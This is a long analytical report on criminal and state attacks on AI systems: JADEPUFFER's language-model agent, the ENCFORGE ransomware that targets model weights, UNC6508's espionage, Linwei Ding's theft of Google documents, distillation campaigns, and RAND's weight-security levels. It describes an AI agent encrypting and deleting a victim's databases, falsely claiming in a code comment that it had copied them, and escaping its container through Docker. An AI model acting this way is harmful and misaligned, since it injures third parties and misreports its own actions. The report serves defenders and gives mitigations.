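Both attacks began on the same server, which ran Langflow, free software for building applications that use language models. Langflow has a function that checks whether Python code is valid, and anyone could once use it to run programs on the server without logging in. Langflow's developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in version 1.3.0, whereas Ray's developers had defended their missing login for two years. CISA added the Langflow flaw to its list of exploited flaws in May 2025, more than a year before Sysdig reported the attacks.

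Clark (2026) writes in *JADEPUFFER*, Sysdig's report on the first attack, that Langflow servers often hold keys for AI providers and cloud accounts, and that people tend to set them up quickly, without network protection. The server in this attack was probably a honeypot. Sysdig had planted text on it for intruders to find, and Clark mentions a stolen file landing "inside the jail", a term for an isolated environment. But the agent used the server to attack someone else's database.

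### The first attack

The agent searched the Langflow server for keys and passwords, then tried default logins on the systems it could reach from there. Its main target was another company's server, which ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for other applications. The agent encrypted 1,342 of these settings with a function built into MySQL, deleted the originals and left a ransom note in the database. It then began deleting entire databases.

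The script made a random encryption key, displayed it once and did not save it. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. This conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the output of another command had reached the attacker's terminal, so the key could survive in the agent's logs. Even with the key, the victim could not restore the deleted databases. The agent claimed in a code comment that it had already copied them to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

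Payment might not have reached the operator either. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, which appears often in language models' training data. It is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins. The model may have reproduced the address from its training data, or the operator may control the wallet.

Sysdig has good evidence that a language model ran the attack. When a login failed, the agent found the cause and sent a 15-line correction within 31 seconds. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Michael Clark described a more direct test. Like Reworr and Volkov, Sysdig's researchers plant text for a language model to find. They hide a file's location in paragraphs of ordinary prose, sometimes in a rare language, and watch whether the intruder goes there.

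A human still made the important decisions. According to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, Clark later explained that someone chose the victim, set up the servers and gave the agent a database password from an earlier break-in. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who thinks this person was an amateur. An experienced extortionist would have made sure to keep the key and receive the money.

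### ENCFORGE

The operator returned to the Langflow server within days. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes the new program, ENCFORGE, which corrects the earlier mistake with the key. ENCFORGE encrypts files with a secret key made for each run, then encrypts that key with a public key built into the program. Only the matching private key, which the operator keeps, can unlock it. The operator can therefore offer to restore the files for a ransom, and a victim who pays has some chance of getting them back.

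ENCFORGE encrypts only parts of each file, which is faster than encrypting all of it and usually enough to make the file useless. This saves a lot of time on model weights, since a single file can take up many gigabytes. The program first closes any software that is using the files, and it can resume after an interruption without encrypting the same file twice. After leaving a note that gives the victim seven days to make contact, the program deletes itself.

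Langflow was running in a container, which should have kept the intruder out of the host machine. But the container had access to Docker's controls, so the agent could order Docker to start a second container with full access to the host. To do this, the agent wrote and revised six scripts in five minutes and 24 seconds. The last script was supposed to copy ENCFORGE to the host, run a trial scan, encrypt the files and count the results.

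It is unclear whether ENCFORGE ever ran there. The agent had failed to download the program, probably because it asked for the wrong filename. The final script then tried to copy the program from the folder where the download should have put it, and Clark does not explain how a copy could have got there. Sysdig's researchers obtained their own copy from the attacker's server. The Hacker News points out that they published no count of encrypted files, so their evidence shows only an attempt.

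The server held no models, Clark told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. Sysdig has described one session with ENCFORGE and no other victims, and nobody has shown that ENCFORGE has encrypted any company's model. The researchers found no sign that the attacker copied data during the session. ENCFORGE has no code for sending files over a network, though an operator could steal files with another tool before encrypting them.

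### What the file list shows

ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types, including several formats for model weights, such as SafeTensors and GGUF, as well as training data formats and vector indexes. Vector indexes represent a company's documents as numbers so that an AI system can search them by meaning.

Sysdig's report lists 22 file types under the headings for models, indexes and training data, about one in eight of the total. Some are also common outside AI. Parquet files, for instance, hold tables of all kinds, so ransomware aimed at any company with a lot of data might include them. SafeTensors and GGUF are used almost only to store models, so somebody must have added them on purpose.

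The program's built-in instructions are better evidence of its maker's intent. They explain how to add more file types and give two examples, both from AI: the LoRA adapter, a small file that changes how a larger model behaves, and an outdated format for model weights. A maker thinking mainly of office documents would be unlikely to choose either.

Clark goes further and says that ENCFORGE was designed for AI systems rather than adapted to them, but the evidence fits either explanation. The program also looks for Apple office documents and stored Mac passwords, and it contains code to close Outlook and Word on Windows. Its maker may have started with an ordinary file encryptor and added AI formats. Clark suspects that the maker used AI to write it, in which case a language model might have chosen the examples. The operator did, however, send it to a server that was likely to hold AI files.

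### Who made it and whether it was for sale

Nobody has publicly identified ENCFORGE's maker. Its ransom note contains the same email address as the note from the first attack, which is good evidence that one operator carried out both attacks. Crystal Morin of Sysdig said on the podcast that the two notes also shared a cryptocurrency wallet, but the ENCFORGE note that Sysdig published contains no wallet address. The email address does not show who wrote the program, because a buyer would also have put their own address in it.

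Clark thinks the operator invested in better tools between the attacks. A few days is a short time to develop a program with its own key generator and code for Windows, even with AI's help. The operator may have already had the program or obtained it from someone else.

The program was probably not widely sold. Sysdig reports no advertisement, price or second user, and the threat-intelligence services it checked had no record of the program. Users can choose additional file types and label each job, and the ransom note says that every victim has a different key. These features would suit a product with several customers, but one careful operator would want them too.

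Clark takes one of the job labels, "gcp_h1", as a sign of a wider campaign against machines in Google's cloud. The label could equally be the agent's name for the only machine it was attacking.

### Stolen models held to ransom

In a healthcare case that Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of 2026, thieves took drug research and a proprietary AI model and threatened to release both, Mitchell reports. ITmedia adds that they also took company data and AI research. In another case, a maker of software for generating media with AI lost source code, prompts, scripts for its models, passwords or keys, and "skills", which are reusable instructions for AI agents.

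Mandiant has not named these victims or said how much the thieves demanded, whether anyone paid, or whether the material later appeared online. It is also unclear how much the models added to the pressure to pay. The healthcare company might have feared the release of its drug research just as much without an AI model. The media company's business was AI, and the thieves took many of the parts a competitor would need to copy its product.

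The most detailed list of supposedly stolen AI files comes from a break-in at the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, which the company disclosed on June 11, 2026. Novo Nordisk confirmed that intruders had copied data, without names, on patients in some clinical trials. A group calling itself Dragonfly claimed to have much more, according to Help Net Security's *Another healthcare firm attacked days after Novo Nordisk breach* (2026). The group's list included 16 gigabytes of model checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), 407 megabytes of training data, the source code, and logs from 113 training runs.

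Novo Nordisk has not confirmed the claim about its models. The date and industry match Google's description of the second-quarter cases, but nobody has said this was one of them. If the list is accurate, the models were probably small and might be fairly cheap to retrain. The research would be worth more than the computing time. A competitor could use logs from 113 runs to see which approaches had worked and avoid those that had failed.

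### When each threat works

Encrypting a model pressures its owner only if they need that copy. Many companies use models that anyone can download, and they can replace an encrypted copy in an afternoon. But a version they have adapted with their own data may exist nowhere else. Publishing a stolen model harms the owner only if the model was secret, and a backup doesn't prevent that harm.

| Model | Threat to keep it encrypted | Threat to publish it |
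|---|---|---|
| Public model, unchanged | Weak, because the owner can download it again | None |
| Public model adapted with private data, no backup | Strong if adapting it was expensive | Depends on what the changes reveal |
| Secret model with a safe backup | Weak | Strong |
| Secret model without a backup | Strong | Strong |

A company that buys a decryption key can test it on a few files, but one that pays to prevent publication has only the thieves' promise that they have deleted their copies. That promise may not bind the thieves' partners, as TeamPCP found when ShinyHunters began extorting victims with data TeamPCP had stolen. The thieves can also return and demand more money.

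In most of the ransomware cases that Mandiant handled, the attackers had also stolen data to use for extortion, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. A gang that did this to an AI company could demand money even if the company had perfect backups. In the first attack, JADEPUFFER's agent claimed to have used a simpler method, copying the databases and deleting the originals. If that had been true, the operator could have sold the data back to the victim without encrypting anything.

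### Restoring a model or training it again

Clark estimates that rebuilding an adapted model for business use would cost $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and engineering time, though Sysdig gives no detailed breakdown. The estimate covers several training runs, including the experiments needed to get a good result. A company that still had its code and notes could skip most of the failed experiments, so retraining should cost less than the original training. If the training data were also gone, the company would have to collect it again first, which could cost much more.

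The costs with a backup are easy to work out for an imaginary company. Suppose that its model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, which makes a file of 140 gigabytes. Storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, and the company keeps the last 12 weekly copies. After an attack, two engineers spend three days cleaning the system and restoring the model, at $1,000 a day each. The company also loses up to a week of further training, worth $5,000. All these figures are assumptions:

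- Storage: 140 × $0.02 × 12 = $33.60 a month, or about $400 a year
- Recovery: (2 × 3 × $1,000) + $5,000 = $11,000

Sysdig estimates that retraining the model would cost roughly 7 to 45 times as much as recovering it. Downtime would widen the gap. If the model earned $5,000 a day, three days offline would mean $15,000 in lost earnings, while six weeks offline for retraining would mean $210,000.

The backup also makes a decryption key less valuable. Suppose the company thinks paying gives it an even chance of getting a working key. Without a backup, and ignoring time offline, it might rationally pay up to half the cost of retraining, or $37,500 to $250,000. With a backup, the key would save it only the lost week of training, so it should pay no more than $2,500, which is hardly enough for an extortionist to bother negotiating.

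These figures are for one model. Companies often keep several versions on shared storage, Clark notes, and ransomware that reaches it can encrypt them all in one run. Retraining five versions would cost $375,000 to $2.5 million if each needed a full rebuild, while backing them up would cost about $2,000 a year.

### Backups that survive the attack

Ransomware gangs know that backups reduce their income. They are "systematically targeting backup infrastructure", according to Mandiant's annual report, quoted in National Law Review's *Mandiant M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). In 2025, a group called UNC2165 destroyed a victim's backups before deploying ransomware, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). ENCFORGE contains code to delete the recovery copies that Windows keeps automatically. A second copy of the weights on the same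 storage system is therefore little protection. At least one copy should be offline or in storage that nobody can alter for a set period, even with an administrator's password.

Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, recommends that companies back up their models along with training and test data, vector indexes and records of where each model came from, according to SC Media's *JADEPUFFER agentic ransomware returns, targets AI assets with ENCFORGE payload*. A company with only the weights could put its product back online but might be unable to improve it.

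Software that runs a model usually needs to read the weights but not change them. If it has read-only access, ransomware that takes over the software can't encrypt the weights. Read-only access would not stop a thief from copying the weights, or an intruder from encrypting them after gaining control of the whole machine, as JADEPUFFER's agent tried to do through Docker.

Companies that use Langflow can block the route JADEPUFFER took by updating Langflow and removing its access to Docker's controls. Sysdig recommends version 1.3.0 or later, but CISA has since listed two more Langflow flaws that attackers have exploited, so The Hacker News advises updating to at least 1.9.1. Companies also have to replace any keys an intruder has already stolen.

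JADEPUFFER's AI agent, like others, was not stealthy. In the first attack it sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, many of them to correct its own errors. Morin told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that the extortion part of that attack, up to the destruction of the database, took about 30 minutes. An automatic alarm could have stopped it in that time.

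## Theft of models and AI research by spies, competitors and insiders

Extortionists have to tell a company what they have stolen, but a spy's theft is usually worth more if the owner never finds out. UNC6508, the Chinese state group that targets North American research institutions, went unnoticed for more than a year. Competitors can exploit an AI model by asking it millions of questions and training their own models on the answers, and employees can copy files they already have permission to open for their jobs.

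### UNC6508 in medical research networks

The break-ins Google has traced to UNC6508 involved REDCap, web software medical researchers use to run surveys and store study data. The group targeted healthcare providers, academic medical centres and US military health institutions, according to CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that’s been lurking in networks undetected*. Google has not named the victims. Together they employ thousands of people and have research budgets in the billions of dollars, according to the Reuters story *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* in The Straits Times.

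Google doesn't know how the group first got in. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers went undetected in North American research institutions for a year* (2026) reports only that Google saw the group probing outdated versions of REDCap on several targets. REDCap's developers fixed several critical flaws during 2023, so an unpatched flaw is the most likely explanation, but The Straits Times is wrong to report it as fact.

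The earliest known victim was a medical research university. The intruders reached its REDCap server in September 2023, searched it for database passwords and, three months later, installed malware that Google calls INFINITERED. The malware recorded every username and password entered on the login page and hid them in REDCap's database for the group to collect. It also inserted itself into each new version of REDCap during upgrades, so updating the software would not have removed it.

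More than a year after the break-in, the group used a stolen password to take over an administrator account. It then created an email rule of the kind organisations use to check that staff follow company policy. The rule, whose name the group misspelled as "Patroit", copied any message containing one of nearly 150 search terms to a Gmail account. This step needed no malware, so a malware scan would not have found it. Some of the search terms were also misspelled, and Google's analysts think a person updated the list by hand.

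The terms covered AI, military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, unmanned vehicles, cyber warfare and medicine, along with the phone numbers and email addresses of people in these fields. Some followed events in China. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the group searched for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, around the time of an outbreak in Guangdong province in July 2025. AI was one of many subjects on a list that seems to have changed with the government's needs.

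CyberScoop dates the group's presence at the university from September 2023 to November 2025, which is 26 months, but *A hidden hand in the research lab*, from UT Austin's research-security office (RSOC), gives 14 months. Patrick Whitsell, a senior security engineer at Google, told CyberScoop that the known victims are probably a fraction of the total. Google has disabled the Gmail account and warned the organisations it identified, but the group is still active.

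There is better evidence that UNC6508 wanted AI research than that it got any. Infosecurity Magazine reported that by September 2026 Google was describing proprietary AI research as a specific target of the group. Google has only shown the group stealing passwords and email. Emails can reveal a laboratory's plans, results and failed experiments, but they rarely contain a model, because weights are usually far too large to email. INFINITERED could also download files, so the group could have copied a model from any server that held one, but nobody has reported that it did.

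### A spy's model on a victim's machines

The model that Google suspects UNC6508 of running in victims' clouds was open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* states that Google observed the group doing this. Ticong reports only a suspicion, which is safer and suggests that the doubt is about who installed the model, not whether anyone did. Neither article names the model or describes what the hackers used it for.

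The free computing is worth less to a government than to a criminal. A small open-weight model can run on a single Nvidia A100 GPU, the kind that the Ray hijackers looked for. An A100 rents for $3 to $4 an hour, so running the model continuously for 30 days would cost $2,160 to $2,880, which a state intelligence service can afford.

Secrecy is probably the bigger attraction. The February 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, by Google Threat Intelligence Group, shows how much a provider can learn from spies' prompts. UNC795, a China-based group, used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and develop tools for break-ins. Its requests triggered Gemini's safety systems, the model refused to build the prohibited tools, and Google disabled the group's accounts. Another Chinese group, APT31, posed as a security researcher and asked for help planning tests against specific American targets,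 so Google learned which organisations it was interested in.

Hackers who run their own model avoid this exposure and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. They could also have it read the victim's documents where they are stored, which would avoid a large, suspicious data transfer, though Google has not reported UNC6508 doing this.

The method has drawbacks for a spy. The best open-weight models are weaker than the best commercial ones, and a new GPU machine adds a charge to the victim's bill that somebody may question. Research institutions are good places to hide such a machine because, as Ticong points out, they already use a lot of computing power. She recommends that they trace every unexplained workload to a named project and user.

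She also warns that resetting a stolen password does not remove the servers, scheduled jobs or email-forwarding rules that an intruder created with it. Similarly, upgrading REDCap, as Google advises, closes old flaws but does not remove INFINITERED, so an institution that already has the malware needs to remove it first.

UNC6508 seems to have made its main tool, INFINITERED, for itself, since Google describes it as custom malware. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North America* reports that the group also used accounts obtained in bulk and networks that hide where traffic comes from. It may have bought these from dealers, but a large state group could also have created the accounts or borrowed the network from another part of the government. There is no public record of UNC6508 buying or selling anything.

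### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and his work on its data centres gave him access to confidential AI designs. According to the US Justice Department's indictment, he uploaded files to a personal Google account for about a year, starting in May 2022. He copied text from internal documents into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded the PDFs. This got around Google's monitoring, which checked for people moving the original files.

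While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, which planned to build systems for training AI models. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as though he was at work while he was in China. Google learned of his company in late December 2023, after he had presented it to investors in Beijing and resigned from Google.

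The stolen documents described Google's AI supercomputers, including its own AI chips (TPUs), its GPU machines, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one system. The charges do not mention model weights. Someone with stolen weights can run a finished model at once, but can't easily make a better one. Ding's documents could have helped a company build the machines to train its own models, though this would still have taken several years and heavy spending on chips and engineers.

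In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that the documents were not secret because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury disagreed, but access that broad is a real weakness in Google's security. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to ten. The judge had not yet sentenced Ding when the Justice Department announced the verdict.

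Economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure. The verdict concerns his intentions and doesn't establish that Chinese intelligence recruited him or that the government received the files. Prosecutors also didn't describe him buying tools or access, since he already had both through his job.

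### How distillation copies a model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Suppose a company sends the teacher a million programming problems and saves the solutions. It then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's solution to each problem more likely. Developers measure the student's error on each word as −log p, where p is the probability the student gave to the word the teacher used. If that probability was 1%, the error is about 4.6, and if it was 50%, the error is about 0.7. Training lowers the average error over all the saved solutions.

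Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for their customers. Google sells a distillation service.

The student learns to imitate the teacher on the kinds of questions the company asked, and may be no better than before on others. It does not receive the teacher's weights, code or original training data. It also may not learn to refuse dangerous requests as the teacher does, especially if its training data included no such requests. Anthropic gives this as one of its main reasons for concern. The company still needs a capable model to start from and enough GPUs to train it.

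A model's reasoning is the most valuable thing to copy. Models such as Gemini work through a problem in a long private text before they answer, and a student model trained on that text can learn how to reach the answer as well as what it is. Google normally shows users only a summary of this text. In a campaign that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in February 2026, attackers tried to get around this by telling Gemini which language to think in. They sent more than 100,000 prompts over a wide range of tasks, apparently to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack as it happened and protected the full reasoning.

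### From 100,000 prompts to more than 100 million

Eleven days after Google's February report, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the model. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from using it for distillation.

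DeepSeek is the most famous of the three but had the smallest campaign. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to explain its reasoning step by step, grade other answers, and reword politically sensitive questions to pass censorship. MiniMax concentrated on programming and coordinating AI agents. It moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

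In September 2026 Google described a campaign that sent its models more than 100 million prompts through thousands of stolen logins or fraudulent accounts, according to ITmedia. That is a thousand times as many prompts as in the campaign from Google's February report. But two examples chosen by Google can't establish a growth rate, and Google may also have become better at recognising that thousands of accounts belonged to one customer.

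Anthropic published new accusations in the same month. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a report by The Hacker News, lists Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi, Moonshot and DeepSeek among the accused. It attributes 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba campaign that targeted the reasoning of two versions of Claude Opus. Some companies allegedly passed their customers' questions to Claude without telling the customers, who would have received Claude's answers under another brand. This would have given the companies real questions to train on.

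Just Security considers it clear that China's progress in AI did not come from engineering alone. The disclosures only partly support that, because their figures count questions and don't measure how much the accused companies' models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly says the disclosures reveal little about distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole.

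Even a small campaign could be useful, though. In its 2025 paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek reported that smaller models became much better at reasoning after training on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped to produce. By that standard, 150,000 well-chosen answers from Claude would be a helpful addition, but they could not account for a whole model.

### Why distillers buy access

The price of the answers was probably not what led these companies to use false accounts. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens at the 2024 price of Claude 2, $0.024 per thousand:

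16,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.024 = $384,000

The campaign with 151 million exchanges would have cost about $3.6 million on the same assumptions. Both totals leave out the cost of the questions, and newer models have different prices. Even so, a large AI company could afford several times as much, but it could not open an account in its own name and keep it.

Resellers solve that problem. According to Tom's Hardware, the three companies in Anthropic's February report used commercial services that resell access to leading models. One service controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' questions with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic still noticed the distillers' questions because they were repetitive, very numerous and narrowly focused on particular skills.

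The distillers are therefore the clearest buyers among these spies, competitors and insiders, and they may be some of the largest customers of the pooled accounts that also serve people looking for cheap tokens. ClawBeat also reports that the campaigns in the September report used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, and that some companies bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. A reseller that keeps transcripts can sell the same answer twice, first to the person who asked the question and then to a company that wants to train on it.

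AI companies have tried to prevent distillation. Google says its defences can block accounts and make its models' answers less useful for training a student model. Such measures may have moved the problem to other companies' models. The Information reports in *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, citing people with direct knowledge, that many Chinese developers turned to Gemini in late 2026 after Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder.

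### Is it theft?

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's accusations or to journalists when TechInformed covered the story in February 2026. The evidence linking the accounts to the three companies comes from Anthropic, and no court has tested it. Other accusers support parts of Anthropic's claims. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models.

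Google calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft and, in a shorter post about its February findings, compares it to corporate espionage (Google, 2026). It attributes the attempts it saw to private companies and researchers worldwide, not to governments. The White House has promised to act against what it calls "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". Fortune (2026) presents this as a dispute over where theft ends and normal industry practice begins.

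The case against calling distillation "theft" is fairly good. Nobody breaks into a server, the original model still works, and a distiller with a paid account has bought the answers. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so an AI company may not own what its model writes. Anthropic and its competitors also trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

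But how the distiller gets access also matters. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false names has deceived the seller and broken its contract, whatever it does with the answers. Using stolen cards and keys is theft, and the victims include the cardholders and account owners. Google has a stronger claim to the private reasoning than to the answers, because it takes steps to keep the reasoning secret. It would be most accurate to call distillation copying, and to keep "theft" for cases in which the distiller also stole the access.

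### Has anyone stolen a leading laboratory's weights?

No leading AI laboratory has publicly confirmed that outsiders broke in and took the weights of one of its top models. But weights have leaked when outsiders passed on files that a laboratory had given them. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

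The closest thing to a confirmed break-in happened at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker got into an internal messaging system and stole details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. In 2026, TeamPCP reached devices belonging to OpenAI employees, but that does not mean it reached the model weights. Of the companies that lost models to extortionists that year, those identified were users of AI or makers of specialised products.

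Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that it had seen no direct attacks on leading models during 2025 by the state-backed groups it tracks. The finding doesn't cover groups it doesn't know about or attacks it failed to notice, and it may be out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of Google's findings for the second quarter of 2026 describes attempts to steal AI research and models that went "beyond AI labs". This implies that laboratories were among the targets, but the summary reports no theft from one.

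The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that none has happened. UNC6508 stayed in a university's network for more than a year, and a laboratory that discovered a theft of weights might keep quiet to protect its reputation or a government investigation. But a very large file is harder to steal unnoticed than a few emails, and the leading laboratories watch their networks more closely than most universities can.

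### RAND's five levels and the laboratories' own claims

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, identified 38 ways to steal weights. It also proposed five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop. The resources in the table are the report's rough guide to what one attack at each level might involve.

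| Security level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
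| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion |

Ding belongs at the third level, even though he worked alone and spent almost nothing, because a valid login replaces most of the effort listed in the table. UNC6508 is harder to place. It was patient and had its own malware, and Google has some evidence that it is a large group with several teams, which would suggest the fourth level. But its known victims were medical institutions with far weaker defences than an AI laboratory's.

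RAND's researchers concluded in 2024 that the fifth level was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Their near-term advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and planning for dishonest employees.

The laboratories have since adopted some of these measures. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls with its model Claude Opus 4. One requires a second person to approve access to the weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Because the files are so large, the speed limit gives the security team far longer to notice a theft. A thief could copy a one-terabyte file in about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, but would need nearly four months at a hundredth of that speed. Anthropic said that it had not designed these protections to stop sophisticated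 insiders or the most capable state attackers, so they did not fully cover RAND's third level.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version of its safety framework recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. The framework does not certify that Google's systems meet these levels.

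Anthropic cited RAND's judgement about the fifth level when it revised its safety policy in February 2026, arguing that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements without government help. That is a fair reading of RAND's report, but it also means that Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories, was not promising to keep its weights safe from a determined state.

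## How far AI infrastructure is following the path of the cloud

Over about seven years, attacks on cloud accounts grew from break-ins through unsecured dashboards into a trade in tools, keys and lists of targets. The seven AI cases contain most of the same elements, but the evidence for them is uneven. Where a case covers several incidents, the table shows one of the best-documented incidents.

| Case | Target | How attackers found it | Tool | What they sold, and in what form | Who paid for it | Strength of evidence |
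|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray hijackings | Training clusters | Test jobs sent to many addresses | Mining programs and a worm | Nothing known | No known buyer | Strong for mining, weak for stolen models |
| ComfyUI scanner | Image-generation servers | Scans of cloud addresses | A scanner that also installed malware | Possibly access to relays | No known buyer | Strong for the tool, uncertain for the number of victims |
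| Storm-2139 | Microsoft customers' AI accounts | Partly unknown, perhaps through public leaks | De3u and a relay | Continuing access at several prices | Customers, number unknown | Detailed, but no court has tested it |
| Jet Night | Companies' cloud AI accounts | Keys from a thief who supplied the service | An LLM Mixer | Monthly subscriptions | Subscribers, number unknown | Strong for the stolen keys and the bill, weak for the customers |
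| LiteLLM compromise | Developers' computers and build systems | Victims installed a tampered package | SANDCLOCK | Stolen credentials, sold or shared with partners | Other criminals, unnamed | Strong for the theft, moderate for the sales |
| JADEPUFFER | A Langflow server and a database | A known flaw in Langflow | An AI agent and ENCFORGE | Nothing known, but it demanded ransoms | No known payment | Strong for the attempt, none for an encrypted model |
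| UNC6508 | Research institutions | Probes for outdated REDCap software | INFINITERED | Nothing known | No known buyer | Strong for stolen passwords and email, weak for AI research |

Three of these attackers sold, or allegedly sold, something, in each case access or credentials. Storm-2139 may also have sold software. The UNC6508 row does not include the AI companies accused of distillation, which allegedly bought access from resellers.

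### When each stage reached AI

All five stages from the cloud's history have now appeared in AI. Each date below is when the attack happened or, if investigators don't know that, when it was first reported.

| Stage | Early example in AI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic use of exposed services | Miners in open Kubeflow systems | 2020 |
| Purpose-built automation | A script that tests stolen keys for ten AI services | May 2024 |
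| Theft of credentials | Stolen cloud credentials tried on Claude | May 2024 |
| Division of labour and resale | Storm-2139's toolmakers, suppliers and users | July 2024 |
| Extortion and espionage | Theft of secrets from OpenAI's internal messages | Early 2023 |
| | Threats to publish stolen models | Spring 2026 |

The stages happened out of order. Linwei Ding started copying Google's designs before a hacker stole secrets from OpenAI. Both thefts began more than a year before Sysdig described LLMjacking, and extortion over stolen models came last.

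Automation, credential theft and resale appeared at almost the same time. The attackers in Sysdig's first report already had a script for testing keys and a relay for sharing them. Resale was still a guess then, and in The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024), Sysdig's Alessandro Brucato said only that attackers could use a relay to make money if they wanted to sell access. The first good evidence of a resale business is Microsoft's account of Storm-2139, whose members were using stolen keys by July 2024.

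Whether AI crime developed faster than cloud crime depends on the starting point. Resale of stolen model access began about five months after the earliest miner that researchers noticed on a Ray cluster, in February 2024, but about four years after the Kubeflow miners of 2020. Cloud crime took roughly four years to go from the break-ins at Aviva and Gemalto to the stolen hosting accounts that Lacework found on sale at the end of 2021. The 2024 starting point is probably more useful for AI, because there was hardly any paid model access to steal in 2020. Crystal Morin of Sysdig also thinks that LLMjacking became a commercial trade faster than expected.

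Some thieves have become quicker at using stolen keys. In 2020, TeamTNT stole decoy Amazon keys from Cado but had not used them by the time Cado published. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), by the blogger hrbrmstr, describes an operator who took 53 decoy Amazon keys over six days and tried them on the cheapest text model in Amazon's Bedrock service within ten seconds of each theft. The operator disguised the visits as those of web crawlers from AI companies. One operator may not be typical, but this one had automated a step that TeamTNT apparently had not.

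AI thieves could also draw heavily on the methods and markets of the earlier cloud trade. The attacker Sysdig reported got in through Laravel, as Androxgh0st's users did, and TeamPCP had attacked Docker and Redis before it infected LiteLLM. Telegram channels and forums already had buyers for stolen accounts.

### The cloud story again

Morin makes the fullest case that AI infrastructure is following the path of the cloud. She argues that criminals industrialise each new resource and that AI is "just the next substrate" after the cloud and cryptocurrency mining. On this view, defenders already know most of what they need to do: make keys expire sooner, limit what each key can access, and watch for unexpected charges.

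Google Threat Intelligence Group expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking because, as Help Net Security explains, the resale market lets them make money quickly while the victim pays. It also expects them to automate the search for exposed keys and exploit more flaws in the software that routes requests between models, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

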